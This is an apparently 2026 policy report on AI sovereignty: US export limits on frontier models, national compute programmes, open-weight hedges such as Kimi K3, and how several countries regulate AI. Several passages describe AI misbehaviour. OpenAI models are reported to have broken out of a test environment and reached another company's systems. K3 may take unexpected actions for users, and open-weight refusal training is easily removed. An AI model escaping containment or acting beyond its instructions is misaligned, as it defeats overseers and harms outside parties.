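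An ally that wants to keep its access needs to know which findings lead to which restrictions. CAISI already tests frontier models, but as Hoefer points out, no published standard connects its results to consequences. Anthropic has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is the incremental-risk test, under which Anthropic says it should have won the argument in June, so governments that adopt the draft would also be accepting the company's side of that argument.

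### Later releases and the value of assurances

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had asked for the limit, and OpenAI described it as a short-term step towards wider release. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had received a request, whereas Anthropic had received a binding order. The difference was small for foreign users, who had no access on the first day in either case.

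The limits have not become permanent for every strong model. Anthropic has since put a successor on general sale through its own platform and the big American clouds, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. But negotiation with the government before release, in which foreign customers take no part, has become more important. When asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now know about the "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The review process under the executive order of 2 June is formally voluntary, but a developer that declines risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

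Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, but doubt that anyone would fully believe them. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy in February, four months before the order. Woodward and Rogoyski's closest precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

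Allied governments can keep using American models while they look for a second source, as Europeans kept using GPS while they built Galileo. The hard part is deciding how much to spend on that source. The June order was a reason to raise p, the risk of withdrawal in the earlier bargaining example, but one 19-day episode cannot establish how large p is. Published criteria, advance notice and an exemption for allied cyber agencies would each give foreign governments a reason to lower their estimate of p, provided that a commerce secretary could not cancel them by letter.

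## National compute programmes and open-weight models

A government that wants a second source of AI can fund domestic computing capacity, or download a model published by a foreign developer and run it on the hardware available to it. Most governments need both, since a downloaded model needs chips to run. Official announcements of these programmes often give a single total that includes both chips already in operation and chips the organisers hope to buy by 2030.

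### Five programmes and what they have delivered

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion), some 44% of it for compute. Approved cloud companies, most of them Indian, offer their chips at agreed prices, and the mission pays up to 40% of the bill for startups, universities and public bodies. The 34,381 chips counted earlier are therefore the ones these companies offer, which the government has not bought. The official count passed 38,000 by the end of 2025.

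The subsidised price averages about 65 rupees per chip-hour, or 74 cents at the exchange rate that Singh and Sengupta use. The 70-billion-parameter training run in the earlier example takes about 4.4 million H100 hours, which would cost around $3.2 million at that price. The run would also occupy 10,000 chips, more than a quarter of the pool, for 18 days. The average price includes weaker chips than the H100, so the actual cost would be higher, but a well-funded startup could still afford it.

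The European Union's compute programme has two tiers. One consists of AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with extra AI hardware and staff who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, chose 19 of them between December 2024 and October 2025, some before their machines had arrived. The largest working system is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

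The second tier is still mostly a target. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. At the $35,000 per chip that Pilz and colleagues estimated for Colossus, five gigafactories would cost $17.5 billion, so the budget is plausible. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a single American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips.

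Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, cost £225 million and serves mainly researchers. The government has promised to expand public AI compute twentyfold by 2030.

South Korea's 2025 budget included 1.46 trillion won for about 13,000 chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and companies over several years. The government also gives chips to selected companies that train Korean models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped one of them, Naver Cloud, partly because one component of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

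The gap between pledged and installed compute is widest in Africa. Forty-nine African countries endorsed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to Syed and colleagues. By comparison, a $300 million investment in Africa Data Centres by the US government's development finance agency produced 31.3 megawatts of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs. Kenya's best-known project is a campus at Olkaria that would run on geothermal power, which Microsoft and G42 announced in May 2024 as part of a $1 billion package. The plan covers a building and its power supply, starting with 100 megawatts, with no stated number of chips.

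### Four layers of control

The word "sovereign" covers several kinds of control with very different prices. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates give a rough scale:

- Control over data needs laws, auditors and the legal power to inspect systems, so it costs little.
- Running models on domestic machines costs tens of millions of dollars to the low hundreds of millions.
- Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or to a field such as health costs less than $10 million per model, if the hardware is there.
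- Training frontier models costs billions, and the developer has to spend more each year to stay at the frontier.

They add tens of millions a year for people who can test and operate the systems, as the middle two layers fail without them. They also cite an industry analyst who finds that most of the economic value and nearly all the legal exposure come from running models, while most of the announced money is for training them.

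India's scheme is strongest in the two middle layers. The startup Sarvam trains models on Indian languages, and public services in health and education use these models. South Korea goes furthest towards the fourth layer because it insists that its companies train their own weights, but these models are well below the scale of the leading American ones. A European gigafactory could in principle train a model near the 2026 frontier, but the frontier will have moved by the time it opens. British scientists mostly use Isambard-AI to adapt and study models. Kenya would gain a data centre that is subject to Kenyan law and run by an American operator.

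| Programme | Working, on offer or funded | Still a pledge | Layer it secures best | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | 34,381 chips at 14 cloud companies | Further additions to the pool | Running and adapting models | Chips and their software |
| EU factories and gigafactories | 19 factories chosen; about 24,000 chips in JUPITER | Four or five sites of about 100,000 chips | Running and adapting models; training mid-sized ones | Chips and their software |
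| Britain's Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 | Research and adaptation | Chips, their software and the company that built it |
| South Korea | About 13,000 chips funded in 2025 | More than 260,000 chips, public and private | Training national models | Chips and their software |
| Kenya's Olkaria campus | No chip count | 100 megawatts in a first phase | Location of data | Chips, software, investors and cloud operator |

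All five programmes rely on chips subject to American export law. Most also rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Engineers must rework and retest systems written for CUDA before moving them to another maker's hardware, so a government that finds a second chip supplier still faces months of work. Dependence on a cloud operator is the most urgent of these dependencies, because the operator can end a service at once. India, the EU, Britain and South Korea have domestic operators for the machines above, but Kenya would not.

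Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country other than the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They think the better national programmes give a country control over how AI is used, on what data and under whose law, and provide a fallback.

### Open-weight models as a cheaper hedge

That fallback is usually somebody else's open-weight model, which keeps working whatever the American or Chinese government does. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that open models are cheaper to adapt to local languages and needs, which explains much of their appeal in developing countries. It predicted that the withdrawal of the two American models in June would push more governments towards Chinese ones.

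Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. In comparisons run by the evaluation company Arena, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at coding web interfaces. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text in general while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot published the model's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This let other companies serve the customers that Moonshot could not.

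### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, covers only cyberattacks and is based on two exercises.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws. For each one, the model earns credit for every stage it completes: reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing memory it should not touch, and finally running code of the attacker's choice.

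The other exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to work through its 32 steps. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks until then, and with the best American closed models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
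|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 performed clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the leading closed models. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of K3's true success rate, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in about 15% of ten-attempt tests. The gap in the average step reached is stronger evidence, as is the absence of any full exploits. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberately vulnerable route, so a well-run company's network would be harder to attack.

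The comparison flatters the closed models, which the testers ran without their outer safeguards. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

The assessment does not give the gap in months, but a separate UK AISI study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, does so for earlier models. It finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to the study, this does not predict whether open models will soon make the same jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. K3 did not complete any exploit, which suggests that open models had not made that jump on the hardest tasks by July.

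The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

How well an open-weight model serves a dependent state as a hedge depends on the task. A model several months behind the frontier is good enough to translate forms or draft letters. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much defensive security work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first, does not need a frontier model either. Finding an unknown flaw before a well-equipped attacker does may need one, and K3 is a poor substitute for that task.

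### Safeguards that anyone can remove

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, block requests and ban accounts. UK AISI explains that nobody can apply these measures to every copy of a model once its weights are public. The remaining protection is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. CAISI (2026) also says in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that anyone hosting the model can get round its safeguards.

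According to a Just Security article that calls for US restrictions on Chinese developers, CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. The reports found that the models had weak safeguards and gave political answers close to the Chinese Communist Party's line. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

Criminals can download K3 whether or not a government uses it, so declining to use it does not prevent misuse. Hosting the model raises other risks. The government has to build the filters and logs that a closed developer would have supplied. It also has to limit what the model may do unsupervised, because Moonshot warns in its release notes that K3 may take unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. A public service that uses K3 to answer questions about history or politics would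 also need to check its answers for slant.

### Whether China will keep publishing

China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and others in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to both closed and open models, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026).

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. While the government considered comments, companies had to register any export of these technologies before making it.

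The draft would require licences for a large model's weights and core technology if the model meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model is known to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of it. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, crosses the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, which would also cross it. According to that article, the size test applies only to models trained on sensitive Chinese data. ChinaTalk and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*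 (2026), treat size and training on sensitive data as separate grounds for control.

The ministry says it wants to encourage open releases. The draft does not cover anything already in the public domain, which protects existing copies of K3. According to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a spokesman promised automatic licences for new open-source releases, which would let companies export almost immediately after reporting. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The rules were still a draft on 17 November.

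In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets this as showing that Beijing can stop the flow, though it has not decided to do so. Automatic licences are easy to grant, but the ministry could make approval less automatic without a new law.

The draft also leaves online access to Chinese models uncontrolled, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. A dependent state would prefer the reverse, because a supplier can end online access more easily than any other form of access.

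If China stopped publishing open-weight models, governments would keep the ones they had, but a model seven months behind the frontier would be 19 months behind a year later. American policy could also make these models a weaker hedge. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Those reports led 179 technology founders and companies to ask for continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights and keep the capacity to run them, rather than count on a download site staying open.

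### GPS, Galileo and encryption

Satellite navigation shows that allies will spend heavily to guard against a loss of access that may never happen. To avoid relying on GPS, Europe paid for Galileo, and Russia and China paid for their own systems, GLONASS and BeiDou. Together the three cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even harder to believe for AI, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

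The comparison breaks down because Galileo had a fixed target and frontier training does not. A satellite that gives an accurate position today will give an equally useful one in ten years, yet Galileo still began its first services only in December 2016, years behind schedule. The hardware and energy costs of frontier training have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. On that trend, a budget that covers one training run this year will cover less than a tenth of one two years later.

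Encryption is the better precedent for open-weight models. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Other countries did not need to spend billions to obtain encryption, because software is cheap to copy. AI chips and training runs are expensive, as satellites are, but finished weights can be copied like encryption software. A country can rely on copying weights for as long as somebody else pays for the chips and training and publishes the result.

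### Electricity, water and duplicated effort

The environmental objection depends heavily on the data centre's size and location. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 chips drawing up to 2.35 megawatts. It would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid, compared with 13,795 on India's, 1,964 on Kenya's and 412 on Sweden's. A Bangladeshi ministry that rented chips in Sweden would cut its emissions by a factor of about 35 but give up control of the machines.

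Water matters less at this scale. With evaporative cooling in the Emirates, the same cluster would use up to 34 million litres a year, less than 200 residents use at the national average of over 500 litres a day. Cooling the chips in a sealed bath of liquid would save 98% of that water. But if the planned five-gigawatt campus used evaporative cooling throughout, which its operators can avoid, it would use about 73 billion litres a year on the same assumptions, as much as some 400,000 residents.

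Finding a site for a national compute cluster is harder in Bangladesh. More than a fifth of the country's land floods in an average year. Power cuts are already common, so a cluster would compete with homes and clinics for electricity.

Duplication is a bigger problem for training models than for running them, because chips spread across many national centres cannot easily do the work of one large cluster. South Korea pays several companies to train similar models, which creates competition but splits the hardware. Pooling hardware across borders would help, but countries would have to share control of it. Running models for everyday requests does not require a large cluster, and several independent sites are harder to cut off than one.

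### Effects on safety rules

Governments seeking data-centre investment have a reason to avoid strict rules, because developers can build in another country instead. The evidence that governments avoid strict rules for this reason is mostly circumstantial. The EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems while it was seeking money for gigafactories, but the technical standards for those duties were also late. Syed and colleagues found that the AI strategies of Bangladesh, the Emirates and most African Union members cover buying compute in detail but barely mention or omit water, the grid and emissions. These gaps may reflect a wish to attract investors, but they could equally be oversights by busy officials.

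Some countries, however, are adding rules while they expand compute. South Korea brought a binding AI law into force in January 2026 while it was spending on chips, though it promised at least a year without fines. Malaysia, which has attracted a lot of data-centre investment, announced disclosure duties for those centres in November under American pressure. Data centres also create opponents. In the United States, opposition to having one nearby rose by 12 percentage points in four months, according to a survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. So far, opponents have campaigned more about power, land and noise than about the safety of models.

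Domestic machines also have the opposite effect, because regulators can inspect them and testers can use them. Britain promised its safety institute priority access to Isambard-AI when it founded the institute in November 2023. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes assessing it could run only some of their tests before the weights were released, and the British institute planned to run its usual set afterwards. An institute that has the weights and enough chips of its own can test a model without asking the developer for permission.

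Access to a data centre is less useful than access to a model. Inspectors can count chips, read electricity meters and ask for customer lists, but none of this shows what a model can do. They can, however, check whether an operator keeps its systems isolated from the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that the company believed was sealed and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of a model's release and neglect how operators contain it. If a government has data centres on its territory and the engineers to inspect them, it can write containment rules and check that operators follow them.

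## What each government means by AI safety

Suppose an American company with annual worldwide sales of $20 billion trains a language model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training would take 100,000 H100s about 58 days at 40% of peak speed, so few companies could attempt it. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and, in December 2026, wants to offer the model as a public chatbot in the United States, the European Union, China, Britain, India and South Korea.

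For each place, the company's lawyers would need to know which risks the government puts first, what brings a model to its attention, which steps are compulsory, and who does the checking.

### United States: hacking ability first

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the main US federal document on frontier models. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals almost entirely with cyberattacks and mentions neither biological weapons nor discrimination. It sets no training-compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to help decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model".

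The company therefore cannot tell from its own records whether the order covers its model, but it can ask. If the order does cover the model, the company can choose to give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early users whom the company and the government select together.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Companies and advisers such as the investor David Sacks lobbied against that draft, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Sacks welcomed the shorter period because developers could now comply without delaying a release. He also understood the order to cover only models with a clear jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos. On that reading, a company could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that the government never asks to see.

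Officials finished the detailed framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That question matters to allies who lost access to Mythos 5 in June. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to join the voluntary scheme.

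CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, covers more dangers than the order does. Its agreements with developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI in 2025 and gained a new task, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

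The US centre for AI safety is small for its job. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring more money.

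On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised technical controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The controls are meant to address cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems when nobody intended it. The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can choose an undemanding auditor or test. It also creates no new legal duties, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting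 but did not sign.

The binding American duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The hypothetical company exceeds both limits. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. California does not test the model itself. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

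States can also loosen their AI laws. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that relies on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements.

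Congress may yet add federal duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the summer of 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would require independent audits and incident reports, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). After Democrats won both houses in November, the bill's Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

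### European Union: compulsory duties and large fines

The EU's AI Act grew out of product-safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them.

Under that chapter, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The hypothetical model used 20 times as many. On 100,000 H100s, it would pass the threshold on the third day of training. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so the notice may be due before training begins. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

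The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's AI Office supervises this and can run its own evaluations of the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

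The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out in detail how developers can meet these duties. It singles out four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that doesn't sign the code still has the same duties and must show the AI Office another way of meeting them.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, kept the duties for general-purpose models. It postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, was mainly about these high-risk uses. For more than a year, the EU will therefore be enforcing rules on risks that also concern the US government, while most of its rules against unfair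 automated decisions do not yet apply.

### China: filing, content tests and a growing interest in frontier risks

China's main binding rules concern what chatbots tell the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Before launching a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A general chatbot easily meets that description, however little compute was used to build it.

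A national standard lists 31 risks for companies to check and sets pass marks. Political content comes first, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. The company puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The 5% limit stops companies from passing by making their chatbots refuse everything. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

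An American company would probably not reach the test. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and the authorities can block foreign services that break the rules. In practice, the requirements would fall on a Chinese company with an equally large model. That model would also exceed the 10²⁶ threshold in the Commerce Ministry's draft export rules, which would matter if the company wanted to send the weights abroad. The draft restricts who can obtain a powerful model but does not require anyone to test it for danger.

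The filing rules do not apply to research or internal use, so a developer could train a model with dangerous abilities and use it in its own laboratory without filing anything under these rules.

Chinese officials have addressed such dangers mostly in guidance. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that a national standards committee and China's computer emergency centre published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments, a rough counterpart to the White House accord. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. These documents are good evidence that Chinese leaders take frontier risks seriously, but weaker evidence of what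 developers do, because outsiders cannot see how often anyone checks compliance.

### Britain, India and South Korea

Britain has no training-compute threshold and no frontier AI law. The AI Security Institute can test the hypothetical model before release if the company agrees. In 2023 the institute promised to study bias and misinformation, as Kraus notes, but when it dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, it announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. Data-protection and online-safety laws may apply to the chatbot, but they do not require anyone to test it for dangerous abilities.

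India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 and concluded that it did not need a separate AI law for now, relying instead on existing laws, such as those on information technology and personal data. The guidelines list risks including malicious use, discrimination, loss of control and threats to national security, and they propose a national database of AI incidents. Companies do not have to register their models or pass a test, but under rules from February 2026 they must label realistic synthetic images, audio and video that their services make.

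South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, both supports and regulates the AI industry. The government's decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the safety duties, and the hypothetical model's compute is twice that. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. If it meets all three conditions, the company must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Other provisions require the company to tell users that they are dealing with AI and, if it is large enough, to appoint a representative in Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, but the government is not yet imposing fines.

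| Jurisdiction | Threshold the model crosses | What the developer must do | What stays voluntary | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Unknown; the cyber threshold is classified | Nothing specific to frontier models | Up to 30 days of early access, CAISI tests, the accord's audits | NSA and CAISI, if the developer takes part |
| California | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a risk plan and a model report; report incidents | Government testing | State officials, from documents |
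| European Union | 10²⁵ operations, 20 times over | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce risks; report incidents | Signing the code of practice | The Commission's AI Office |
| China | No compute threshold; the public chatbot triggers filing | Assess security, pass content tests, file the algorithm, label output | The AI Safety Governance Framework and industry commitments | The internet regulator |
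| Britain | None | Nothing specific to frontier models | Tests before release | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees |
| India | None | Label realistic synthetic media | The governance guidelines | Existing regulators, under general laws |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, with two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks; report to the ministry; inform users | Outside certification | The Ministry of Science and ICT |

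### Which developers a compute threshold catches

Lawmakers like training-compute thresholds because developers can calculate a model's compute before training it, and so know early which rules apply. A test of hacking ability, like the NSA's, measures the danger more directly but can't be run until there is a working model. The NSA's test is also secret, so companies cannot plan around it.

Whether a threshold is set at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations determines which countries' companies the rules cover. The largest known Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, are above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the Californian and South Korean threshold of 10²⁶. South Korean developers are also well below 10²⁶, so for now the country's safety duties could fall only on foreign companies. This fits the interest-based model, but Korean officials could instead have copied the number from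 the United States, where President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Compute thresholds also go out of date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match the hypothetical model after eight months using 10²⁶ operations, which would not exceed California's limit, and after nearly three years using 10²⁵. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or let a model do more computation on each question, without adding much to the training total. The European Commission can partly address this problem by designating smaller models, whereas South Korea's extra conditions can only exempt models.

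### Why the risks come in a different order

Competition with China and fear of hackers explain much of the American order. Its stated policy is to harden the country's systems and protect its intellectual property from adversaries, and section 1 refers to "global AI dominance". Domestic politics narrowed the list further. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, according to Kraus, who quotes Senator Ted Cruz's complaint about "so-called 'safety' standards". An official can propose a test for hacking, but not one for racial bias, without raising that suspicion.

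Kraus argued in August 2025 that liberal democracies were retreating from AI safety altogether. That fairly described the previous six months, but the 2026 order and accord brought safety back in a narrower form. The administration changed its policy only in response to models with strong hacking abilities, which suggests that it had objected more to the earlier agenda and its costs than to testing itself.

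The EU's legal powers strongly influenced how Europe ranks AI risks. Its lawmakers based the AI Act mainly on their authority over the single market, where 27 different national laws would have obstructed trade, and they added the protection of fundamental rights. National interests became a factor later. France proposed including general-purpose models in the act, but after the French developer Mistral raised €105 million, France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to argue for self-regulation instead. A former French minister who had co-founded Mistral warned that high compliance costs could kill the company. The episode shows a government changing its position once it had a developer to protect, and Kraus uses it to show that Trump's election cannot explain every retreat from regulation.

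China's Communist Party already controlled online speech, and it extended that control to chatbots through the same regulator. The party fears content that could help people organise opposition or weaken its authority, so a small chatbot with millions of users may concern it more than a huge model in a laboratory. China and the United States, the two countries with the most compute, therefore take opposite approaches to political content. Access to compute can't explain that difference, but it may help explain why both have left the testing of their most advanced models largely voluntary at national level.

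India's government puts development first. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told companies to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models. Startups protested, and the ministry withdrew the requirement two weeks later. India's 2025 guidelines include the principle "innovation over restraint". South Korea's government also wants to build up its AI companies, but it chose a statute with light penalties over voluntary guidelines, perhaps hoping that clear rules would help win public trust.

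Britain's reasons are less well documented. Ministers had delayed their promised AI legislation while pursuing a plan for economic growth, and they renamed the institute days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. A security institute is easier to defend in Washington than a safety institute. Britain also has few frontier developers of its own, so its influence depends on American companies giving its testers access to their models. It therefore has a reason to avoid compulsory rules that might damage its relationship with those companies.

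### Conflicts, and differences of wording

The clearest conflict is over content. A chatbot would fail China's content test if it gave a frank account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but might pass if it refused to discuss them. CAISI, however, has treated answers that follow the party line as a flaw in Chinese models. A company can't satisfy both governments with the same answer, so it has to run two versions or give up one market. The American constitution severely limits the government's power to dictate what a private chatbot may say, but the government can still decide what it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies.

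The hypothetical company can comply with the AI Act's compulsory tests and also volunteer for American ones, so the two testing regimes do not conflict in the same way, but the governments do disagree. The Trump administration has lobbied against the AI Act, and in February 2025 the president threatened tariffs in response to foreign measures that discriminate against American technology companies, as Kraus describes. The Commission could legally fine the company $600 million, but its officials would have to consider how the US government might retaliate.

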